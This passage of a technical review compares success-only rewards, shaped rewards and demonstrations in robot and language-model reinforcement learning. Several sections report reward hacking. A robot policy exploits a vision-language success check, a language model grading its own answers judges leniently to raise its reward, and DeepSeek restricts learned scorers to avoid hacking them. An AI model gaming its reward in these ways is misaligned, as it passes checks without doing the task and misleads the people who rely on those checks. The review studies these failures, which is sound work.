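The agent failed all three tasks with each of the several values of λ and p tested, with and without relabelling. The reward wasn't obviously misspecified. With λ = 1 and p = 1, for example, leaving the box exactly on the target earns the most reward, again ignoring discounting. But a clumsy push often moves the box the wrong way, and the shaped reward penalises this immediately. Some agents learned not to touch the box at all. Under the success signal, a bad push is penalised no more than doing nothing, so the agent can keep experimenting until it has learned from relabelled attempts how boxes move.

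This is evidence against simple distance rewards rather than against shaping in general. As Andrychowicz and colleagues acknowledge, successful shaped rewards for such tasks were usually more complicated. The relabelling scheme also mattered. *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (2018) repeated the comparison but drew half the replacement goals at random from the full range of possible goals. The distance reward then worked reasonably well, though the success signal still did best on all three tasks. Agents were scored by success rate, which favours those trained on success.

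### Stacking blocks with and without demonstrations

Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, combined relabelling with 100 human demonstrations to teach a simulated arm to stack blocks. The success signal was 1 only when every block was in its place. They also tried a reward that counted the blocks in place at each step:

| Blocks | Reward | Demonstrations and reinforcement learning | The same, with some attempts starting partway through a demonstration | Copying only | Relabelling without demonstrations |
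|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | success signal | 99% | 97% | 65% | 0% |
| 3 | success signal | 99% | 89% | 1% | 0% |
| 4 | success signal | 1% | 54% | not run | not run |
| 4 | blocks in place | 91% | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | blocks in place | 49% | 50% | not run | not run |
| 6 | blocks in place | 4% | 32% | not run | not run |

The first block starts in position, so a stack of two requires one placement and a stack of three requires two. If each of the copy's placements had succeeded independently 65 per cent of the time, it would have finished 42 per cent of the three-block stacks. It finished 1 per cent, which fits the theory that errors compound. Relabelling without demonstrations failed because an arm that moves at random almost never grasps a block, so there was no lifted block to relabel as a success.

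The way the trainers used the demonstrations also mattered. When they first trained the policy to copy and then continued with reinforcement learning, it succeeded no more often than with copying alone. The algorithm depends on a second network, the *critic*, which estimates how much reward will follow an action. The critic was still untrained when reinforcement learning began, and its inaccurate estimates ruined the copied policy almost immediately. The successful method kept the demonstrations in the training data throughout and continued to train the policy to copy them, but only where the critic estimated that the demonstrator's action would lead to more reward than the policy's own. This let the policy improve on demonstrators who sometimes dropped blocks.

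With four blocks, success-or-failure feedback was no longer enough. Starting some attempts partway through a demonstration raised the success rate from 1 to 54 per cent, and rewarding each block in place raised it to 91 per cent. But when the agent was rewarded for each block without the copying term, it placed one more block and then stopped. A complete stack still had the highest score, but the agent wasn't yet good at stacking, so continuing risked knocking down blocks that were already earning reward.

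Nair and colleagues repeated the training only twice for four and five blocks and ran it once for six, so the smaller differences in those rows may be due to chance. The jump from 1 to 91 per cent is probably too large to be due to chance.

### Adding detail to the signal

A broader comparison also favoured more frequent feedback. In *A Study on Dense and Sparse (Visual) Rewards in Robot Policy Learning*, Mohtasib, Neumann and Cuayáhuitl (2021) trained four algorithms on four simple tasks: balancing a pendulum, pushing an object and two kinds of reaching. One reward was the negative of the remaining distance or angle, and another was 0 at the target and −1 elsewhere. They also trained an image classifier on ten demonstrations of each task and used its estimated probability of success as a reward, either directly or rounded to pass or fail.

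The average success rates were 77 per cent with the exact distance and 63 per cent with exact pass-or-fail feedback, compared with 57 and 50 per cent for the two classifier rewards. Without PPO, an algorithm that failed almost everywhere, the averages are 94, 82, 73 and 64 per cent, and more than half of the gap between exact distance and exact pass-or-fail feedback comes from one algorithm on one reaching task. Classifier errors therefore reduced success more than the switch from distances to pass-or-fail feedback did. They reduced it most in the reaching tasks, where the arm could hide the target from the camera.

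A distance works well for reaching, but it isn't much help with a cabinet door. DrS, which Mu and colleagues developed as an alternative to hand-written rewards, uses yes-or-no markers for the stages of a task, such as whether the robot has hold of the handle. For each stage, a classifier learns to distinguish attempts that got further from attempts that didn't. The reward in a given state is:

r = k + α·tanh(classifier output)

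Here k is the number of stages completed. The tanh function keeps the learned term between −α and α, and α is less than one half, so a state in a later stage always gets a higher reward than a state in an earlier one. The designer chooses the stages, and the classifiers replace the hand-tuned distances and weights. Mu and colleagues trained such rewards on some objects and reused them to teach new agents to handle others. On some tasks, these rewards worked about as well as human-written ones. But by choosing the stage markers, the designer also decides part of how the agent does the task.

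Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, obtained step-by-step feedback without markers. Their classifier learns to tell whether a state and action came from a successful or a failed attempt. If f is its estimated probability of success, the reward is:

r = success signal + λ·log( f / (1 − f) )

A fixed limit keeps the logarithm from becoming too large. The logarithm is about 1.1 for a movement that is three times as common in successful attempts as in failed ones, and about −1.1 for one that is three times as common in failures. The agent therefore gets feedback at every step, even though the trainer provides only success labels.

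Tsao and colleagues proved that when actions have predictable results, any policy that maximises the reward with the added term also maximises the success rate. In such an environment, an agent that has succeeded after a certain action can succeed from there again. The proof doesn't cover environments in which chance affects the results, where an action might earn a bonus for a lucky success.

Their simulated experiments kept the starting policy and the algorithm fixed and changed only the reward. With the new reward, a large pretrained robot model improved on four tasks from success rates of 10 to 30 per cent to 90 per cent, in about half as many steps as it needed with the success signal alone. On three kitchen tasks, the new reward raised success to about 90 per cent, while the success signal alone brought no improvement. All of these policies had first learned from demonstrations. The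 classifier also needs some successes to learn from.

An agent can also get useful feedback before its first success if the success check measures how close a failed attempt came to succeeding. In *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals*, Zheng, Vasile and colleagues (2026) wrote their checks in *signal temporal logic*, a language for conditions on the order and timing of events. Suppose a drone must enter a region within five seconds and always stay above a minimum height. If its closest point to the region is 0.3 metres away and its lowest point is 0.5 metres above the minimum, its margins are −0.3 and +0.5. Both conditions have to hold, so the score is the smaller margin, −0.3. The attempt failed because its score is negative, and a positive score would have meant success.

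Zheng and colleagues used a simulator that can calculate how a small change in each action would alter the score. They trained 64 policies together, which shared improvements but also pushed each other towards different behaviour. On five of six tasks, this method had a higher average success rate than three standard algorithms with separately written dense rewards. In one task, a drone had to wait in one region, enter another before a deadline and then return home. The new method succeeded in 88 per cent of attempts, and none of the standard algorithms exceeded 0.02 per cent. On a task where the drone had to return a ball, the new method succeeded in only 11 per cent of attempts, compared with zero for the others.

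Part of the advantage came from the search method. Success on the waiting task was 45 per cent with the same population of policies but a dense reward, and zero with the logical score but only one policy. Zheng and colleagues compared two kinds of detailed feedback, and didn't train any agent on success or failure alone. The logical score also changes the objective slightly. A policy that passes by 1.0 half the time and otherwise fails by 0.2 averages 0.4, more than a policy that always passes by 0.1.

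### Tasks with no observed success

In *SynthDemo-RL*, Kingetsu, Kurihara and colleagues (2026) measured how much demonstrations add when a policy has no observed successes to learn from. They started with a large model that controls a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. It had learned a set of simulated tasks from human demonstrations. They tested it on 57 altered versions of these tasks, in which objects had moved or the goal was different. It failed all 50 trials on 27 of them. Its true success rate on some of those 27 may not have been zero, since a policy that succeeds 6 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of failing 50 times in a row.

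After reinforcement learning on the success signal alone, the model completed 10 of the 27 tasks at least once in tests. It failed every test on the other 17, including three tasks it had sometimes completed before training.

For the alternative, Kingetsu and colleagues built an automated teacher that read the exact positions of objects from the simulator, chose a grasp and followed a scripted sequence of movements. When an attempt failed, a language model used the record to revise the script. The teacher eventually produced 50 successful demonstrations of every task. The researchers trained the robot model to copy these, then trained it on the success signal with the same algorithm and number of attempts as before.

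Copying alone gave the model some success on all 27 tasks. Average success over all the altered tasks was as follows:

| Training | Objects moved | Goal changed |
|---|---|---|
| None on the altered tasks | 30% | 30% |
| Success signal only | 42% | 68% |
| Synthetic demonstrations only | 56% | 54% |
| Synthetic demonstrations, then the success signal | 98% | 97% |

Both models had the same amount of reinforcement learning, but the one with demonstrations also had the extra copying and a teacher that knew where everything was. The result therefore doesn't show that demonstrations are a more efficient source of information, but it does show that success-or-failure feedback worked even with little initial success. When objects had moved, tasks on which the model succeeded less than half the time after copying alone reached an average of 97 per cent after reinforcement learning, compared with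 98 per cent for the other tasks.

The demonstrations didn't have to be especially good either. On the original tasks, a model that copied synthetic demonstrations succeeded 57 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for one that copied the same number of human demonstrations. After both had trained on the success signal, the model that started from synthetic demonstrations succeeded 96 per cent of the time and the other 97 per cent.

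## Experiments on physical robots

Robots in a laboratory have to learn from hundreds of attempts rather than millions. Somebody has to put the parts back after each attempt, and a bad movement can break them. Without a simulator, the distances used in a shaped reward are hard to measure, and success can be hard to detect. Several groups have still trained real robots mainly on success signals, with good results, though all of these robots also learned from demonstrations.

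### Twelve tasks with one kind of reward

The fullest test is of HIL-SERL ("HIL" stands for "human in the loop"), the system that Luo and colleagues used for the memory card. They trained it on twelve tasks. In some, two arms fit a panel onto a car dashboard or stretch a timing belt over its pulleys. In others, one arm flips an object in a pan or knocks a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip.

The system keeps two stores of data. The first starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the second records the robot's experience during training. Each training batch takes half its examples from each store. A critic network learns from these examples, and the policy shifts towards the actions that the critic rates highest. The demonstrations help by supplying the first successes, but the policy is never trained to copy them.

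A person also corrects the arm when it gets stuck or heads for a state it can't recover from, and these corrections go into both stores. Luo and colleagues intervened often at first and not at all by the end of training. They advise against long takeovers that carry an attempt through to success, because these make the critic's estimates too high. A likely reason is that a skilled operator can rescue the arm from bad positions, so those positions look promising in the data.

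For ten of the tasks, Luo and colleagues also trained a policy that only copied human actions. It had as many demonstrations and attempts as HIL-SERL and a similar number of corrections. For the Jenga and pan tasks, where a person can't easily step in, the comparison policy copied 50 and 200 demonstrations. A selection of the results:

| Task | Hours of training | Success, copying | Success, HIL-SERL | Seconds per success, copying | Seconds per success, HIL-SERL |
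|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 100% | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Picking up and inserting a USB plug | 2.5 | 26% | 100% | 13.4 | 6.7 |
| Clipping a cable | 1.25 | 95% | 100% | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Car dashboard | 2 | 41% | 100% | 20.3 | 8.8 |
| Timing belt | 6 | 2% | 100% | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Jenga | 1.25 | 8% | 100% | not given | not given |
| Flipping an object | 1 | 46% | 100% | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Average of all twelve | | 49.7% | 100% | 9.6 | 5.4 |

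Each figure comes from 100 trials. A policy with a true success rate of 97 per cent would have about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding in all 100, so any of these policies may still fail occasionally. The conditions also varied little. The memory card's starting position changed by up to 4 centimetres and 6 degrees, and some tasks always started the same way. Luo and colleagues didn't test the policies in unfamiliar surroundings, and they had to train a new policy for each task.

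The two methods needed about the same human effort, apart from collecting examples for the success check. But HIL-SERL could also learn from what the arm did on its own, which isn't possible with copying because no expert chose those actions. Extra demonstrations didn't raise the success rate of copying on the pan task, where a policy that copied 20 demonstrations succeeded 47 per cent of the time and one that copied 200 succeeded 46 per cent.

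The memory-card policy trained on few attempts. It took 32,000 steps at ten steps per second, or about 53 minutes of movement, and each attempt could last at most 100 steps, so there were at least 320 attempts. If the arm had started with a success rate of one in 10,000, it would probably not have received any reward in that time.

### What the demonstrations and corrections contributed

Luo and colleagues repeated three of the tasks with less human help:

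| Training | Memory card | Car dashboard | Flipping an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success signal only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Success signal and 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| HIL-SERL | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Copying 200 demonstrations, no success signal | 12% | 35% | 46% |

The first row matches the block-stacking simulations, where an agent without demonstrations never finished a stack. In the second row, demonstrations were enough for one task, helped with another and achieved nothing on the third.

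The dashboard result is surprising because a policy that only copied 200 demonstrations succeeded 35 per cent of the time. The demonstrations therefore contained useful information, but reinforcement learning couldn't exploit it without corrections, possibly because HIL-SERL's policy starts untrained. With two arms and attempts of up to 200 steps, the policy may never have got close enough to the demonstrated states for the critic's value estimates there to help. Corrections, like DAgger's labels, cover the states that the policy reaches, and they also help more attempts succeed.

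Starting from a policy copied from demonstrations and staying close to it worked badly on the harder tasks. Luo and colleagues tried an existing method that pulls the policy towards the demonstrated actions throughout training. With 200 demonstrations, it succeeded 8 per cent of the time on the memory card task and 18 per cent on the dashboard task. Staying close to a copied policy that rarely succeeds preserves its mistakes. A similar constraint had greatly improved AlphaStar, but AlphaStar's copied policy was already better than most human players.

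### Numbers that remained in the specification

In tasks that involve grasping, Luo and colleagues added a small penalty to HIL-SERL's success reward whenever the policy operated the gripper. A policy that opens and closes the gripper needlessly can still succeed, so the success reward alone does little to discourage this.

The discount factor also matters, since it makes an early success worth more than a late one. For the memory card it was 0.97 per step, so a success after 4.8 seconds (48 steps) is worth 0.97^48, or about 0.23, and one after 8.3 seconds (83 steps) is worth 0.97^83, or about 0.08. This explains why the trained policies were faster than the copies, whose training didn't reward going faster than the operator. Maximising the discounted reward is also not strictly the same as maximising the success rate. A policy that succeeded in 4.8 seconds but only 40 per cent of the time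 would score about 0.09, slightly more than one that always succeeded in 8.3 seconds. In these experiments the policies became both fast and reliable, so the conflict didn't arise.

Luo and colleagues limited force in the robot's controller instead of the reward. For most tasks, the controller acts like a spring that pulls the gripper towards the position the policy has chosen. They capped the distance between that position and the gripper's current one, which also capped the force. The cap protected the parts from the first random movement onwards, whereas a penalty would have taught the policy to press less hard only after it had pressed too hard, perhaps on a fragile part.

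### One label for thousands of steps

HIL-SERL trains a small network from scratch for each task. *π∗0.6*, by Amin, Aniceto and colleagues at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, also trains with demonstrations, corrections and success labels, but it starts from a large model that had already learned many tasks. The paper came out in November 2025, and its conference version appeared at Robotics: Science and Systems in July 2026. The model takes camera images and a written instruction and controls two arms at 50 steps per second. Its tasks included making espresso with a professional machine, folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes.

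A person labels each attempt as a success or a failure. The method, Recap, turns that label into a reward for every step:

- 0 at the last step of a successful attempt
- −C at the last step of a failed attempt, where C is a large constant
- −1 at every other step

The total reward for a success is therefore minus the number of steps it took, so faster successes score higher. The constant C prevents the robot from getting a higher score by failing quickly. Without it, a robot that dropped the coffee holder after 10 seconds and ended the attempt would score higher than one that served an espresso after 100 seconds.

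The designer still has to choose C, which sets how much speed to trade for reliability. If C is 10,000, for example, lowering the failure rate by one percentage point is worth 100 steps, or two seconds.

An espresso attempt can last 200 seconds, or 10,000 steps, and gets only one label. To work out which actions mattered, Amin and colleagues trained a second network, the *value function*, to predict the total reward still to come from any moment of an attempt. After an attempt ends, the computer can calculate the actual total for each moment and use it as a training target. A success that took 3,000 steps provides the targets −3,000, −2,999 and so on up to 0. A failure provides large negative targets throughout. The network learns an average over many attempts, so its prediction reflects both the chance of success from that moment and the time it will take.

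Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025), the company's own summary of the work, gives the example of a robot that picks up the coffee holder at a bad angle and later can't fit it into the machine. The failure happens at the machine, but the mistake was in the grasp. With some invented numbers, suppose that C is 10,000 and that 1,000 steps remain after the grasp, whether the attempt succeeds or fails. If the robot fails 5 per cent of the time after a good grasp and 50 per cent of the time after a bad one, the values are:

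good grasp: −1,000 − 0.05 × 10,000 = −1,500

bad grasp: −1,000 − 0.50 × 10,000 = −6,000

The value function therefore registers the mistake as soon as it happens. Recap scores each action by its *advantage*, which compares the value before the action with the value 50 steps later:

advantage = reward over the next 50 steps + value 50 steps later − value now

If the value just before the grasp is −3,000, the good grasp has an advantage of −50 − 1,500 + 3,000 = 1,450, and the bad grasp has an advantage of −50 − 6,000 + 3,000 = −3,050.

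In the last stage, Amin and colleagues trained the model to copy the actions in all the data, good and bad. They added a short text to its input indicating whether each action was positive, meaning that its advantage was above a threshold. They usually set the threshold so that about 40 per cent of the actions in the robot's own attempts counted as positive. Human corrections always counted as positive. When the robot works, its input always includes the positive text, so the model produces the kind of action that followed that text in training. This resembles success conditioning, but it filters individual actions instead of whole attempts, so a good grasp can still count as positive in an attempt that failed for another reason.

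### What practice added

Before this training, the model had learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots, then from demonstrations of the task itself. The espresso robot then practiced, making 414 attempts on its own and 429 with corrections. For the boxes, Amin and colleagues collected 600 attempts without corrections and 360 with them in each of two rounds.

Practice more than doubled *throughput*, the number of successes per hour, for espresso and for a varied laundry task tested on button-up shirts, and cut the failure rate roughly in half. The final success rate was above 90 per cent on every task except the varied laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours. Throughput on the box task fell after the first round of practice, then rose to twice its starting level after the second.

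The baseline in these comparisons is the model after training on demonstrations but before practice. The practised model was therefore trained on more data of every kind, including corrections. Amin and colleagues didn't test whether spending the same hours on new demonstrations would have helped as much.

An experiment with T-shirts and shorts shows the effect of the success label more clearly, because nobody corrected the robots. Four robots made 300 attempts in each of two rounds. Throughput rose by 50 per cent overall, mostly because the robots got faster. The success rate was already close to its maximum after the demonstrations, and it passed 90 per cent in the first round. Corrections would have been hard to give, since the robots were nearly as fast as the people who recorded the demonstrations.

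Another experiment tested whether practice could remove one fault. The robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar centred and facing up, from a starting position in which the demonstration-trained model often got it wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97 per cent of the time. The main text attributes this to reinforcement learning without corrections, but the appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections among the data collected for the experiment, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the success label alone.

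How the algorithm used the labels also made a large difference. On the T-shirt and shorts task, Amin and colleagues gave the same data to two established algorithms, PPO and one that copied each action with a weight based on its advantage. Both had much lower throughput than Recap and hardly improved on the model trained from demonstrations.

All of these robots started with a policy that already did roughly the right thing. Recap has no special method for discovering new solutions and relies on randomness in the policy and human corrections. Amin and colleagues consider this reasonable when the policy trained by imitation already behaves sensibly. In the SynthDemo-RL simulations, by contrast, most tasks with no observed successes stayed unsolved without new demonstrations.

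### Where the success signal comes from

For Recap, people judged several aspects of each attempt, and Amin and colleagues combined these judgments into one success label. A person also labelled the Jenga attempts in HIL-SERL. Labelling a few hundred attempts takes little effort, but somebody has to be there for all of them.

For the other eleven HIL-SERL tasks, a classifier judged from images whether the robot had succeeded. An operator collected its training images by steering the arm through the task and pressing a button on the hand controller when the arm succeeded. The classifier started from a network that could already recognise everyday objects. When it made mistakes, Luo and colleagues could add similar images to the training set. Its accuracy ranged from 95 per cent for two of the assembly tasks to 99 per cent for passing an object between two arms.

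These figures are less impressive than they sound. The training sets had about five failures for every success, so a classifier that always answered "failure" would be right 83 per cent of the time. The classifier also judges each moment separately, so a failed attempt with 100 steps gives it up to 100 chances to report a false success. If it wrongly accepted 1 per cent of moments, independently of one another, 63 per cent of such attempts would contain a false success. In practice, errors tend to occur together in images that look alike, which makes them easier to find and correct. The computer also started up after the robot had installed the memory card, a solid-state drive and a USB cable, which is some outside evidence that the checks worked.

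A *vision-language model*, a language model that also accepts images, could save the trainer from building a new classifier for each task. The trainer describes the task in words, and the model takes a few frames and outputs 1 or 0. But Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) found in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* that an agent can easily exploit this check. In a simulated task, an arm had to put a nut onto a peg, and the model scored every step. The reward rose during training, but the arm never completed the task.

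Their remedy, Demo2Reward, uses a few demonstrations to improve the written description. A person marks the moments in each demonstration at which the task is complete. A second vision-language model reads the current description, sees examples of the check's mistakes and proposes a new wording. The computer keeps the new wording if it scores better on:

share of unfinished moments rejected + 0.01 × share of finished moments accepted

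The small weight on the second term means that avoiding false passes matters far more than recognising every success. After 100 proposals in each of ten runs, the best description becomes the success check. These are the results for four simulated tasks:

| Task | Successes accepted, before | False passes, before | Successes accepted, after | False passes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a can | 100% | 26.1% | 68.8% | 0% |
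| Putting a nut on a peg | 0.6% | 5.3% | 14.9% | 0% |
| Pulling a box with a stick | 0% | 0% | 41.3% | 0% |
| Putting a square nut on a peg | 33.3% | 1.4% | 6.7% | 0% |

The second row shows why the first experiment went so badly. The check accepted unfinished moments more often than finished ones, which is when training makes a policy worse, according to Rad and colleagues' analysis. The last row shows the drawback of Demo2Reward's new, stricter check, which recognised only one success in fifteen. Even so, policies trained with the new descriptions did better on this task than those trained with the original one.

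The zeros are probably too optimistic. Gumbsch and colleagues measured them on the same three demonstrations they had used to choose the wording. The failures in this data were all early parts of successful attempts, so the check was never tested on a failed attempt, such as one that left the nut lying next to the peg. Some of the descriptions are also odd. One run on a box-closing task produced an instruction to accept an attempt only if the robot had lifted the box off the table, which the task didn't require. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that the wording may fit the demonstrations too closely and fail if the view changes.

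They also tested the method on a real arm that had to place a lid on a pot, using 20 demonstrations and RLPD, the learning algorithm HIL-SERL is based on. After about 100 attempts, the policy trained with the improved description succeeded 20 per cent more often than the one trained with the original, and about as often as one trained with a hand-written check. The hand-written check only tested whether the gripper was within a few centimetres of a target position. This was adequate because the arm started with the lid in its grip, but an arm that arrived without the lid would also have passed.

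### Scores for unfinished attempts

Vision-language models can also estimate how far an attempt has got. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used videos from 24 datasets to train one such model to judge completion and another to estimate progress. They needed no human scores because they assumed that progress is proportional to elapsed time, so a frame 70 per cent of the way through a successful video gets the label 0.7.

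Training hardly improved the model's judgment of completion, which was right 69.2 per cent of the time before training and 69.4 per cent after. Its progress estimates improved more, with the share within 0.2 of the label rising from 42 to 51 per cent. In simulation, the completion reward raised a policy's success rate from 55.6 to 57.0 per cent, and the progress reward raised it to 58.9 per cent. Even the simulator's own reward raised it to only 60.7 per cent. Each figure comes from a single training run and varied by about two points between tests, so the differences are weak evidence for either kind of reward.

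The tests on real robots are more informative. For each of four tasks, a policy trained on demonstrations made 60 attempts. The progress model scored them, and the robot then trained to copy the attempts with high scores, some of them cut off soon after their best moment. Wu, Yuan and colleagues repeated this with scores from the original vision-language model:

| Task | Before | Copying attempts chosen by the original model | Copying attempts chosen by the trained model |
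|---|---|---|---|
| Toy giraffe into a bowl | 38% | 45% | 57% |
| Can onto a cube | 43% | 32% | 55% |
| Opening a drawer | 47% | 18% | 62% |
| Pulling out a tissue | 8% | 95% | 88% |

With 60 trials per figure, gaps of 10 or 15 points could be due to chance, but the fall from 47 to 18 per cent on the drawer probably isn't. That fall suggests that poor scores can make performance much worse even when the robot only copies its own attempts. The experiment didn't test a policy that copied only the attempts a person had labelled successful, so it doesn't show whether the progress score was more useful than a plain success label.

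A model that has learned to estimate progress only from successful videos may misjudge failures, which are common while a robot is still learning. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a policy's own successes and failures to learn a score, the probability that an attempt will eventually succeed given what has happened so far. At the end of an attempt, the correct score is the success label, 1 or 0. Before that, the model is trained to match its own estimate one step later. If a position leads equally often to one scored 0.9 and one scored 0.3, its own score should be 0.6. Training this way gradually spreads the final label back to the beginning of the attempt.

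When a chance of success is used directly as the reward for each step, the robot could gain by waiting in a promising position. Waiting for 100 steps at a score of 0.9 would earn 90, while finishing in 20 steps from a similar position would earn about 18. Wu, Wang and colleagues therefore subtract 1 from every score, which changes these totals to −10 and −2 and makes finishing sooner the better choice. If failure ends the attempt early, subtracting 1 can instead encourage the robot to fail, because failing avoids further negative rewards. Recap's large penalty for failure guards against this.

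On real robots, this method raised success rates by 20 to 26 per cent overall, and by 35 to 36 per cent in conditions unlike those in the original training. In the unfamiliar conditions, continually updating the score on the robot's latest attempts worked 15 to 20 per cent better than keeping it fixed. This fits Gupta and Joshi's advice to remeasure a check's errors as the policy changes. The method needs no demonstrations for the reward, but the policies had first learned by copying demonstrations.

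### Tasks that resist a yes or no

Some tasks have no natural dividing line between success and failure. *BEE* (2026) used a success signal for three tasks but a dense reward, which gives feedback throughout the attempt, for aligning cloth. Success is clearly defined when inserting a memory card, because a card that isn't fully seated won't work. But two edges of cloth can be 2, 10 or 30 millimetres apart, and somebody has to decide which gap is acceptable.

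A strict limit and a loose one each have a drawback. Suppose a robot leaves a gap of between 0 and 50 millimetres, with every size equally likely. If the limit were 1 millimetre, only one attempt in 50 would succeed, so the robot would learn slowly. A limit of 25 millimetres would let half the attempts succeed, but once the robot always met it, it would gain nothing by narrowing the gap further. A trainer could tighten the limit as the robot improved, or use the size of the gap as the reward.

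Using the gap makes sense if a camera can measure it reliably and if reducing it generally brings the robot closer to the goal. Cloth meets the second condition because, when it is nearly straight, it usually needs only another small pull. Other tasks often don't meet it. The peg beside its hole, for example, was close to its target but still had to rise and move sideways.

Cloth tasks don't always need a dense reward. Amin and colleagues' robots learned to fold shirts from yes-or-no labels, and the definition of success included the collar's position. A slightly crooked fold can still be acceptable, so people can agree on a limit that a demonstration-trained robot already meets fairly often. A success signal is harder to use when the acceptable error is much smaller than the robot's usual error, or when every extra millimetre of accuracy matters to the user.

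## Experiments on language models

Trainers of language models usually have an easier start than trainers of robots. During *pretraining*, the model first learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of human text, including worked solutions and computer programs. This is large-scale behaviour cloning, although people didn't write the text to teach the model. A pretrained model can therefore solve some problems before anyone rewards it, and in mathematics and programming a computer can often check the answers.

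### A model trained without worked solutions

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek presented DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model that made success signals a standard way to teach language models to reason. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that the developers took a pretrained model and skipped the usual supervised fine-tuning, because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. The model received a problem, wrote out its reasoning and gave an answer. Its reward was the sum of two parts with equal weight:

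- an accuracy reward, for which a rule compared the final answer with the known one, or a computer ran the model's program against tests
- a format reward for putting the reasoning between two markers

Neither part of the reward scored the reasoning itself. The format reward meant that the feedback wasn't purely success or failure, but the markers are presumably easy to learn.

The developers trained the model with group-normalised updates (GRPO). The model made 16 attempts at each of 32 problems per training step, or about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. Its accuracy on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. When the developers took the most common of several answers to each problem, accuracy reached 86.7 per cent, well above the average human competitor's.

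The starting success rate of 15.6 per cent helps to explain why this worked. If the model had solved every training problem at that rate, 93 per cent of groups of 16 answers would have contained at least one success and one failure, which the model needed in order to learn from a group. Real problems vary in difficulty, so the true share was probably lower. The model's answers also grew much longer during training. It increasingly checked its own work and tried alternative approaches, though the reward depended only on the result.

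DeepSeek avoided scoring the reasoning tasks with a neural network. In its experience, models learn to exploit such scorers during large-scale training, and retraining the scorer takes computing power and complicates the process. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated an extreme form of the problem by letting a model judge its own answers while it trained. The model could raise its reward by judging more leniently. Its score on an instruction-following test graded by exact rules fell from 73.9 to 55.1 per cent within 400 steps.

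R1-Zero's faults were mostly in things its reward didn't measure. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and it was weak at writing and at open-ended questions.

For the next model, R1, the developers brought demonstrations back. They first trained it on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, then used success-or-failure feedback again, with an extra reward for the share of words in the right language. The extra reward slightly lowered performance, but they kept it because people preferred the result. Next they filtered the model's attempts and fine-tuned it on the good ones, along with examples of other tasks such as writing.

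The last round of reinforcement learning added learned scorers for helpfulness and safety, which no simple rule can check. The developers used these scorers only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. R1's training combined demonstrations, numeric rewards and success-or-failure feedback, but used success-or-failure feedback only for tasks with checkable answers.

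### When demonstrations leave little to add

*Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Sagtani and Garg, 2026) tests how much reinforcement learning adds once a model has good demonstrations, which DeepSeek's results don't show. It uses a small model with 3 billion parameters. Each task presents the settings and logs of a faulty AI training run, and the model has to name the fault, calculate some quantities and correct the settings. A program gives partial credit for each part, so the reward is graded rather than success-or-failure.

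| Training | Score on hard tasks | Score on tasks of unfamiliar form |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9% | 34.0% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 32.5% | 37.0% |
| Copying 1,200 demonstrations | 82.8% | 85.5% |
| Copying, then reinforcement learning | 83.0% | 85.8% |

Sagtani and Garg chose in advance to base their main comparison on hard and unfamiliar tasks, the two types where they expected reinforcement learning to help most. Reinforcement learning added 0.22 points on the hard tasks (95 per cent confidence interval −0.06 to 0.51), so the true gain there may be zero. It added 0.33 points on the unfamiliar tasks (0.02 to 0.68). These intervals account for the choice of test tasks but not for differences between training runs, and each method had only one run.

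The copying model still lost about 17 points on the hard tasks, so it had room to improve. But on 95 of the 160 hard tasks that it didn't solve perfectly, all three of its test attempts got the same score. Group-normalised training gets no signal from such ties, even with partial credit, because it relies on differences in score between attempts.

The poor result of reinforcement learning without demonstrations is weaker evidence. The model made 60 × 16 × 8 = 7,680 attempts, about 1/700 as many as R1-Zero, and the experiment doesn't show whether millions of attempts would have closed the gap. The demonstrations were also as good as they could be, because the program that generated the tasks supplied the correct answers. Where such answers are easy to get, it makes sense to have the model copy them first.

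### Copying only when every attempt fails

A trainer who has both demonstrations and a success check can use them in the same stage of training. *SuperRL* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) switches between them problem by problem. The model makes a group of attempts at a problem, and if any of them earns a reward, ordinary reinforcement learning follows. If they all fail, the success check provides no signal to learn from, so the model trains to copy a worked solution to that problem instead.

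Liu and colleagues trained models on five sets of mathematics problems and tested each model on seven. SuperRL beat plain reinforcement learning in 24 of the 35 combinations, did worse in 10 and tied in one. It also beat the usual sequence of copying followed by reinforcement learning in 30 of the 35.

The model copied more often on harder problems, in 728 updates on a hard set called OpenR1 but only 19 on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Yet the largest gain came after training on GSM8K, when accuracy on one difficult test rose from 23.6 to 53.5 per cent. Copying in 19 updates seems unlikely to explain all of that gain, so some of the differences between the methods may be due to chance variation between runs.

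SuperRL did badly when the training set was LIMO, which has only 817 problems, all hard, or HiTab, which consists of questions about tables. On HiTab's test questions, SuperRL got 18.5 per cent right, compared with 30.0 per cent for plain reinforcement learning and 38.6 per cent for copying followed by reinforcement learning.

Liu and colleagues think the method stopped using the demonstrations too early, because a single lucky success is enough to turn copying off. If a model solves a problem 5 per cent of the time, 34 per cent of its groups of eight attempts will contain at least one success. In those groups, the model would not be trained to copy the worked solution, even though it nearly always fails the problem.

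### Partial credit for a proof

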